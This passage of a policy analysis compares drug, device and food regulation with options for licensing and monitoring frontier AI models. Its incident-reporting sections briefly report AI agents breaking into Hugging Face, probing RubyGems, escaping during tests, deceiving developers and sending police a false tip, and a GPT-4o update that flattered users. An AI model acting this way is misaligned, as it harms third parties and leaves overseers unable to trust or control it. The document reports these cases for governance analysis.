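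Liability is also limited because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes that developers of human-level AI pay a deposit before deployment, to be returned once the system has proved safe. They could lose the deposit for deploying an unsafe system without independent certification, even before any disaster occurred. This would give them a reason to wait, but someone would still have to judge whether the system was safe, so the deposit would support an approval process more than replace it.

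### Approval on a promise

Drug regulators sometimes approve a medicine on incomplete evidence and require the company to supply the rest later. The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. A company can get approval for a drug against a serious disease by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. In the EU, the company must renew a conditional authorisation every year until the evidence is complete.

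Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows what can go wrong. The company stopped two large trials in March 2019 because the drug seemed unlikely to work. It later analysed the full data and found that patients on the higher dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial found no benefit. About 40% of patients on the higher dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, most of them without symptoms.

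Biogen's drug aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. In June 2021 the FDA overrode its advisers and granted accelerated approval on that basis, giving Biogen until 2030 to report a trial that would confirm the benefit. The EMA's committee reviewed the same evidence and recommended refusal that December. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, decided to pay for the drug only within clinical trials, and few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced it was dropping the drug and ending the promised trial before it could show whether the drug worked.

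The FDA's assumption that aducanumab would help patients by reducing amyloid was plausible. A similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed patients' decline by 27% in a large trial and won full approval in 2023. But the argument for approving aducanumab early depended on a later study that was never finished.

Other companies have been slow to supply the evidence. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and about a third of those had missed their original completion dates. In 2024 Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63% of them to regular approval, but only 43% had shown a benefit to patients, such as longer life, in a confirmatory trial.

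The problem extends beyond accelerated approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of all the follow-up research that companies promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed 26 of the 85 studies, or 31%. In Europe, the EMA granted 30 conditional authorisations between 2006 and 2016. By the end of that period, it had converted 11 of them to standard authorisations, after about four years on average.

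Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to finish a confirmatory trial quickly, and patients are less willing to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. A conditional licence for an AI model would need the same rule but much shorter deadlines, because a frontier model would be obsolete four years after its release. If the licence expired after a few weeks unless the developer supplied the missing evidence, the developer would bear the consequences of delay.

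### What changes when the product is an AI model

A patient who takes a risky cancer drug accepts the risk in the hope of living longer, but an AI model can also harm people who don't use it, such as hospital patients when a criminal uses the model to shut down the hospital's computers. The FDA's treatment of opioids is a useful precedent because it counts harm to other people. However, simply adding up everyone's gains and losses would let small conveniences for millions of users outweigh a few deaths. Safety regulators often protect bystanders more strictly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally face, and sets the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000.

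The probabilities of harm are also much harder to estimate for AI than for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug reviewers know most of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have long experience of measuring them. With AI, people may identify a danger but be unable to estimate its probability, or may fail to imagine it at all. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests of banks and lenders did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

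Suppose two experts agree that an AI disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and accept the test from the worked example. One thinks the chance that the model is harmful is 1%, and the other thinks it is 10%. Testing the model and approving it if it passes is worth 6.91 to the first expert and −11.9 to the second, so they would still disagree about whether to approve a model that passed. If the test caught 99% of harmful models, the values would be 8.81 and 7.1, and both experts would approve it. A regulator can therefore sometimes make a decision without resolving a dispute about probabilities by requiring a better test. But AI evaluators can't yet show that they would catch anything like 99% of dangerous models.

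A regulator that can imagine a worst case still needs to estimate its probability. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a regulator should not impose the strictest possible rule just because someone can describe a world-ending catastrophe. It should also consider how people would respond to the danger. If it gave every imaginable disaster full weight, it would never approve anything.

Benefits pose a different problem, because the same model may help a programmer, a student and a cancer researcher, and no trial could add up what they gain. It would be more manageable to ask, as the FDA does about treatments, what is already available. If people already have a good model, refusing a new one deprives them only of the improvement. But developers can apply the same reasoning to risk, arguing that their model adds little danger because a rival's is just as capable. If a regulator always accepted that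 argument, each approval would justify the next, and the total risk could keep rising. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline would prevent this.

### The limits that developers set for themselves

Without an official standard, developers have written their own. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These were the thresholds for biological weapons in four companies' 2025 policies:

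| Developer | Threshold | What the company said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Add safeguards before release |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Add security and protections against misuse |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Review a safety case before release |
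| Meta | Gives significant help towards a catastrophic attack, or uniquely enables one | Withhold release in the first case, stop development in the second |

OpenAI and Meta worry about much the same people, but they compare their models against different baselines. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, which stays fixed as other AI models improve. A model meets Meta's strictest threshold only if it would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so a Meta model could fall below the threshold because a rival's model is equally dangerous. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards.

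Anthropic has acted on something like the precautionary principle. In May 2025 it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. It still released the model, which a regulator following EFSA's approach might not have allowed.

These thresholds are defined by what a model can do, and none sets a probability of disaster above which the company must hold the model back. The companies promise to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but they decide what is acceptable, and they earn revenue from the model if they conclude that the risk is low enough.

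Governments have set numerical limits on risk in other industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, regards the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to be above 1 in 5,000 a year. A legislature could set a similar limit for AI and leave scientists to estimate whether a model meets it, much as the EU separates political decisions about food from EFSA's advice. The estimates would be rough and disputed, but developers would at least be held to a limit they had not chosen.

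## Monitoring, changes and withdrawal after approval

Regulators approve medicines before all their harms are known. The Hospitalist reports that most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Trials of that size miss rare harms, as the rule of three shows, so approval is provisional. Companies and regulators keep collecting reports of harm (post-market surveillance), and the regulator can change the terms of the approval or withdraw it.

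In 2017 Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues published a study of how often this happens. They followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. About a third of the drugs (32%) had at least one later "safety event", according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. The researchers counted 123 events of three types:

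- 3 withdrawals for safety reasons
- 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label
- 59 safety communications, in which the FDA alerts the public to a risk

Nearly all of the drugs stayed on sale, so this finding doesn't mean that the FDA wrongly approved a third of them. But Downing, quoted in Pharmacy Times, warned that the risks emerged four years after approval on average, by which time many patients had taken the drugs. Safety events were more common among drugs approved close to a deadline, which fits Carpenter's findings on rushed reviews.

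The rate of safety events after approval depends heavily on which events are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), but that count included ordinary new warnings on the label. Only six drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

### How regulators look for harm

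Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA, and companies must pass on the reports they receive. Reviewers look for problems reported unusually often with one drug. If 3% of the reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% for other drugs, reviewers will read those cases closely. They can't calculate the risk from the reports, because they don't know how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

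Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build a system that uses health records, and the agency launched its Sentinel Initiative the next year, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the FDA's queries on it and send back the results. The records show how many people took a drug, so the FDA can calculate rates of side effects. In 2012 the agency used a pilot version to check many reports of bleeding in patients on the new blood thinner Pradaxa. It found that bleeding was no more common in these patients than in new users of warfarin, the older treatment.

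The EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee reviews side-effect reports and companies' regular safety updates. It can recommend a new warning, a further study, a restriction or a suspension. In 2013 the EU restricted drips containing hydroxyethyl starch, which hospitals used to replace lost blood, because they could injure the kidneys of critically ill patients. Some hospitals kept giving them to these patients, so in 2022 the committee recommended suspending the drips' approval. An AI developer whose terms of service forbid dangerous uses faces the same problem if users ignore the terms.

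The 2007 American law also let the FDA order safety studies and label changes after approval. Companies often finish these studies late (see the figures on follow-up research). Most withdrawals are voluntary, because forcing one takes time. For example, a large trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

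### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The drug was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, describes Merck's VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the heart attack rates as 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen, or about 20 people against 4.

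The FDA received these results in June 2000. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the researchers could suggest that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, rather than that Vioxx had caused them. For that to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Scientists urged the FDA to demand another safety trial, but it did not. The label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results.

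The APPROVe trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Unlike VIGOR, it had a placebo group, and it showed a higher risk of heart attack and stroke after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug because of this finding in September 2004, more than four years after the FDA had received the VIGOR results.

By then more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx. APPROVe found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, and *Early Identification* multiplies the two figures to get a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. This is probably much too high, because many people took the drug for only a few weeks. The FDA's David Graham and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, reports that they estimated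 40,000 to 60,000 deaths.

Individual doctors would have struggled to notice this. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 arthritis patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises the number to 15. A doctor with 100 such patients would see one or two heart attacks either way and would have no reason to report them. Among a million patients there would be 5,000 extra cases, which a system like Sentinel could detect. If an AI model made a common event such as online fraud slightly more frequent, the increase would be just as hard to detect from individual complaints.

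### Reviewing old additives and pesticides

The EU also re-examines products that have caused no scandal. EFSA has been reassessing every food additive that the EU permitted before 20 January 2009, and this programme included the work on titanium dioxide that led to the ban. Pesticide approvals usually last ten years at first and up to 15 years on renewal, so a company has to produce up-to-date evidence to keep its product on the market.

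When the EU reviewed about 1,000 pesticide substances that were in use before 1993, only about 250 passed. About 70 failed on the evidence. Most of the others left the market because companies withdrew them or didn't submit a complete file. Sometimes the sales didn't justify the cost of new studies. Expiry dates therefore remove some useful products along with the harmful ones. They also work poorly when the regulator falls behind. The Commission has often extended approvals while delayed reviews continued.

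An AI licence could expire after months instead of years. People keep finding new ways to get round a model's safeguards and connecting it to better tools, so a test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

### Which changes need permission

Under FDA rules, the way a company may change an approved drug depends on how much the change could affect safety or effectiveness. The AI examples in the table are possible equivalents, not existing rules.

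| Change to a drug | What the company must do | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| New formula or new medical use | Wait for approval | Major retraining, or powerful new tools |
| New container that doesn't affect quality | Notify the FDA and wait 30 days | Small update within limits already tested |
| Stronger warning | Notify the FDA and go ahead at once | New block on dangerous requests |
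| Editorial correction to the label | Mention it in the annual report | New layout for the app |

Letting companies strengthen a warning immediately is sensible, and AI developers would need the same freedom to fix a security flaw. It is harder to tell in advance which AI changes are minor. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The results of automated tests and trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some of the company's expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI began reversing the update on 28 April.

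Users may not know that an AI system has changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that in June 2026 Anthropic quietly downgraded some requests to its most capable model over national security concerns. After criticism, the company promised to tell users when this happened and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The downgrade may have made the model safer, but an outside researcher who tested it during those days could have underestimated its abilities. A regulator would at least need a dated record of every version and every change to the safeguards. It could also approve a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for some AI medical devices.

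### What developers must report

In December 2026, incident reporting for frontier models was mandatory in California and the EU and about to become mandatory in New York. Illinois will follow in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| Rules | Status | Deadline | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Mainly death, injury and catastrophic risk |
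| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Without undue delay | "Serious incidents" |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary, October 2026 | None binding | Agents that cross their operator's limits, and near misses |

The California deadlines come from Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, and the New York details from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

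California's reporting rules did not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. State officials said it fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer must be reported only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

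OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU, but it filed no formal report on its agents' activity at RubyGems, a software registry, or on a German website that the agents had used as a chat forum, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems episode and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation. In October the EU's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future cases may not be.

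Drug companies have to report suspected side effects without first proving that the drug caused them. The American federal guidance comes closer to this approach than SB 53 does. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that the guidance covers cases where an agent crosses its operator's limits, even if no outsider is affected, and provides channels for reporting near misses. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that near-miss reports be compulsory and that independent investigators examine the serious ones.

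A deadline that starts when the developer discovers a problem is of little use if the developer isn't looking for problems. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company didn't notice until late September. Another filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website between May and August. GovAI wants the law to specify which records developers must keep. Requiring developers to review those records on a schedule would also help, since Anthropic found its earlier break-ins only by searching old test runs.

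Companies may also fear that a candid report will help someone sue them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, and New York does the same. California will publish anonymised yearly summaries from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The FDA goes further and publishes individual side-effect reports without patients' names. AI regulators could do something similar once any security hole described in a report is fixed. OpenAI began publishing reports of its models' misbehaviour in September, starting with six cases, according to its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, but the company decides which cases to include.

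### Monitoring use and switching a model off

A drug company rarely sees what happens to a patient, but a developer that hosts a model can record nearly every request and use software to scan for signs of misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, who it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. It banned their accounts and notified the victims. Monitoring can still miss misuse, because some customers pay for privacy terms under which the developer keeps little data, and an attacker can split a task into requests that each look innocent. The developer also can't see what users do with the answers outside its systems.

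A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than a drug. Gold reports in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that Anthropic cut off all customers' access to its most capable systems in June 2026 after a government order. Restoring an older version can be nearly as quick. Withdrawal may hurt businesses that depend on the model, so a regulator could require developers to keep the previous version ready. After public access ends, the developer can still use the model internally unless the order covers that too. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include a power to order emergency shutdowns.

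### Why open weights change the timing

Monitoring and shutdowns don't work once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't see or recall the copies. A later version may be safer, but users can keep running the old one.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that causes damage worth 10 a month, and people take two months to notice it:

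- Hosted model, withdrawn after two months: 0.05 × 10 × 2 = 1
- Open-weight model, misused for three years: 0.05 × 10 × 36 = 18

Surveillance prevents most of the expected damage in the hosted case and none in the open-weights case. A regulator could therefore justify much more testing, or a longer delay, before the weights become public. The difference between the two cases is smaller if defenders can repair whatever the model attacks, or if equally capable weights are already available. Delay also has drawbacks, because open weights let researchers study a model closely and let hospitals, for example, run one without sending patients' records to another company.

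A developer could host the model for several months first and publish the weights only if monitoring found no serious problem. This would give regulators some evidence from real use before an irreversible release. But hosting would not replace tests of copies altered to remove the safeguards.

Incident reporting also works badly for open-weight models because there may be no company to file the report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that covers open models and agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading program (a worm) that changes its strategy from one device to the next. If someone released such a worm, its victims would probably be the first to notice.

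### Who holds the evidence

An AI version of Sentinel would need usage figures as well as reports of harm. Most of that information sits with the developers.

| Signal | Who holds it now |
|---|---|
| Number of requests and tasks | Developer |
| Alerts from misuse monitoring, and banned accounts | Developer |
| Records of tests and internal use | Developer and its testing contractors |
| Dates of model and safeguard changes | Developer |
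| Signs of a break-in | Victims and security companies, if they notice |
| Downloads of open weights | Hosting sites, which can't see later copies |

California receives a small part of this. According to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2025), large developers must send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Even members of Congress have struggled to get basic facts. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, they ask Anthropic for the second time whether anyone collected the network logs from its tests and who was responsible for reading them.

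A regulator could copy Sentinel's design by leaving the data with developers and sending them standard questions, such as how many agents per million tasks reached a system outside their assignment. This would protect users' privacy better than a government archive of conversations. But it would be less independent than Sentinel, because AI developers would be answering questions about their own products, whereas the insurers that answer the FDA's questions don't make the drugs. Inspectors would need the right to check the developers' answers against the raw logs.

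## How the FDA reviews medical devices that use AI

The FDA already decides whether some AI systems may go on sale. A program that looks for bleeding on brain scans is a medical device because of its intended use, so its maker needs the agency's permission to sell it. These decisions are the closest we have to a test of the FDA's methods on AI, although most of the programs do one narrow job for a doctor.

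### Three routes to market

The FDA puts each kind of device in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). Most AI devices have been Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and reach the market through 510(k) clearance. For this clearance, the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not make the new one less safe or effective. Companies can often show this with performance tests instead of a clinical trial.

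If a new device has no earlier equivalent and its risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request and must show that the device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist, took this route in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients. Later devices could then use it as their comparison, and a rival, EyeArt, received 510(k) clearance that way in 2020.

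High-risk devices need premarket approval, the route closest to a new drug application, and the company has to supply clinical evidence. IntuitionLabs, a software company, counted the entries on the FDA's own list of AI devices on 5 September 2026:

| Route | What the company must show | AI devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device already on sale | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | Safety and effectiveness of a new, lower-risk kind of device | 40 | 2.5% |
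| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 21 | 1.3% |

The FDA lists 1,614 medical devices that use AI, up from 1,247 in July 2025, when the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 77% of the listed devices were for radiology. The FDA warns that its list is incomplete.

Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that substantial equivalence is incompatible with machine learning. Congress set up the device system in 1976 for physical objects such as catheters and leg braces, which engineers can take apart and compare. Two programs that look for the same tumour may have learned to rely on different features of a scan, so one may fail at a hospital where the other works well. Kim overstates the case by describing 510(k) as designed to eliminate safety testing. The FDA can ask for performance data, and EyeArt's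 maker ran a clinical trial. But a company can compare its device with one that reached the market by comparison with a third, and all three may never have been tested in a trial. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, concluded that 510(k) clearance could not assure safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it.

### Clinical tests and recalls

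RAPS (2025) describes an audit of the evidence for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. Companies had reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and stated that there was no such study for 218 (24%). Only 12 of the studies were randomised. A randomised trial isn't always necessary. For example, if a program measures the volume of a heart chamber, researchers can compare its measurements with those of specialists on stored scans. But that comparison would not show whether doctors who use the program make better decisions.

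In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Companies began 79 of the recalls (43.4%) within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for all 510(k) devices.

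The 43.4% figure is inflated because many AI devices were new in 2024 and their later recalls had not happened yet. Following each device from its clearance is a better measure, and it still shows that problems came early. 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year, compared with roughly 1.6% in each of the next two years and 0.9% in each of the two after that.

Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another possibility is that large companies sell more devices, so more users find the faults. The analysis did not adjust for sales. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

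A recall means that somebody found a fault and the company acted on it. The action may be only a software correction, and 27 of the 182 events concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which may not involve the AI. One fault in several devices also counts as several events, and the count does not measure how many patients were harmed. A program that misses one tumour in twenty might never be recalled, because the doctors who rely on it would have no reason to suspect it. A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence of safety. The cluster of early recalls is fairly good evidence that more testing before sale would have caught some faults. Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective tests, or clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

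### Getting permission for an update in advance

The FDA's rules assume that a device stays much the same after it goes on sale, but developers can improve an AI program by training it on new data. A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission for certain updates before it makes them. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and accepted the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in August 2025. A plan works as follows:

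1. The company lists the changes it expects to make.
2. For each change, it sets out the data it will use, the tests it will run and the results the new version must achieve. It also assesses what could go wrong.
3. The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application and authorises both together.
4. The company later makes a listed change and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application, but must keep records and tell users what they need to know.
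5. If the new version fails, or the change goes beyond the plan, the company can't use this permission to release it.

Suppose a hypothetical program flags possible bleeding on brain scans, and its plan allows the company to retrain it on scans from a new brand of scanner. When tested on scans that weren't used to develop it, the new version must catch at least 95% of bleeds and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans. The company can immediately release a version that catches 96% of bleeds with an 8% false alarm rate, but not one that catches 97% with a 14% false alarm rate. It needs a new review if it wants the program to detect blood clots too, or to advise patients directly, because those changes alter what the device is for.

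Under this method, the regulator still sets the standard, but the company chooses when to update. The method depends on the company running its own tests honestly and on everyone knowing in advance what the update should do. Uptake has been modest, with about 10% of new AI clearances including a plan by 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

Few, if any, FDA-authorised devices use generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised a generative device. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, is a borderline case. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a fixed protocol with a language model on top for conversation. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices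 through FDA review.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should handle medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has no legal force and leaves open whether the agency would need new powers.

The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. The scale of independence runs from offering information, through telling the user what to do and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics reports several of the agency's examples:

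| What the software does | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Use hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to seek emergency care for chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Order clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A company could not lower its rating by telling users to talk to their doctor. The FDA would look at whole conversations, because one that begins with general information can drift towards instructions. Software that tells everyone to go to hospital would also score badly, because unnecessary emergency visits do harm.

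No company can test every question a patient might ask. The FDA therefore proposes to assess competence, much as medical schools examine students on a sample of cases before letting them treat patients. Automated tests would cover ten subjects, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could run the software on past cases, use actors as patients, or use "shadow deployment", in which the software handles live cases but its answers do not affect care. Only some devices would need a full clinical study.

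Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) explains that a device could pass by performing as well as a median clinician. This standard overlooks a difference in scale, because one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, while a popular program would repeat the same mistake in every hospital that used it.

Most of these devices would run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Google. The device maker would have to test the finished device but may know little about the model inside. The FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer would describe the model's design, training data, known medical failures and arrangements for announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would not see its confidential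 contents. Suppliers of drug ingredients already use similar files. Filing one would not authorise the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to take part.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the competence tests regularly, have clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. Kim objects to weakening a review that is already weak. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's device centre has previously accepted this exchange in principle but has been reluctant to use it. The record of accelerated drug approvals supports the sceptics,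 since companies often finished their promised studies late.

### How doctors, industry and Gottlieb responded

Patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both device makers and model developers, supports the two measures of risk but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two reviewers might otherwise rate the same device differently (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It wants tests of specific tasks instead of a general finding of "competency", and it opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default. The request for clear criteria is reasonable, but the objection to treating patient software as riskier is weaker, because a patient is usually less able than a doctor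 to spot a wrong answer.

ATA Action, a telehealth industry lobby group, wants manufacturers to be accountable for their devices and supports change control plans (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). It also called for joint federal and state "sandboxes", where companies can try products under special rules.

Before the paper appeared, the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the country, had issued guidance that AI should not operate without a health professional's oversight, according to Healthcare Brew. This conflicts with the highest level of the FDA's scale of independence, which allows for software that acts alone.

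Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, separately proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress write a specific law for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. These models would be regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the proposal. A hospital can closely monitor a model it builds, but it is also judging its own work, so the law would still have to provide for an outside check.

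### Reaching patients before authorisation

The FDA is already letting a few devices reach patients before it authorises them. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes how a company can ask the agency not to enforce certain rules while it offers its device to patients in a new Medicare payment scheme for chronic conditions, such as diabetes, back pain and depression. Those rules can include the need for marketing authorisation and the usual research requirements for informed consent and ethics review. The device must not pose a potential for serious risk, and a clinician must supervise the treatment.

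In return, the company agrees to collect data on patients' results and report problems, for example every six months. The FDA expects each company to apply for authorisation eventually, but negotiates the timetable individually. The agency plans to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of medicine. Organisations that treat patients with these devices must also obtain enhanced consent, according to Mondaq's *ACCESS Unlocked Part 2*.

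In July 2026, the glucose-monitoring company Dexcom became the first participant in the TEMPO pilot, with a program that offers "AI insights" to people with or at risk of diabetes. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for these uses. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the pilot also included Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind by September, and that critics say companies largely define their own safety limits.

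*Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) describes Limbic's product, an AI therapy program that can carry out tasks by itself. The product is hard to reconcile with the ban on serious risk because a missed sign of suicidal intent could be fatal, although a clinician should also be following the patient. The FDA asks applicants for performance goals and a statistical plan but does not mention a control group. Many people with depression improve without treatment, so the pilot may be better at finding faults than at proving benefits.

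### What carries over to general-purpose models

Several of these ideas would suit frontier models. If regulators reviewed a model separately from the services built on it, as the EU does with pesticides, a confidential file would let both sets of reviewers use the same evidence without exposing the developer's secrets. Making the file compulsory would matter because developers have little incentive to submit one voluntarily. How independently an AI agent acts is also a useful measure of its risk in any field, because people have less chance to stop a mistake when the software acts alone. Change control plans could cover routine updates, such as a stronger filter, and set the required test results in advance.

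They would not cover a new frontier model, because nobody can list all its new abilities before training. The medical system also depends on knowing what the software is for. Doctors can agree on the right dose or diagnosis often enough to write an exam, and a hospital can compare a program with its own staff. A general-purpose model may give one user a harmless recipe and run a computer network for another, so it would fall into every part of the FDA's grid at once. A competence exam also does not address misuse by criminals, to whom a more competent model is more useful.

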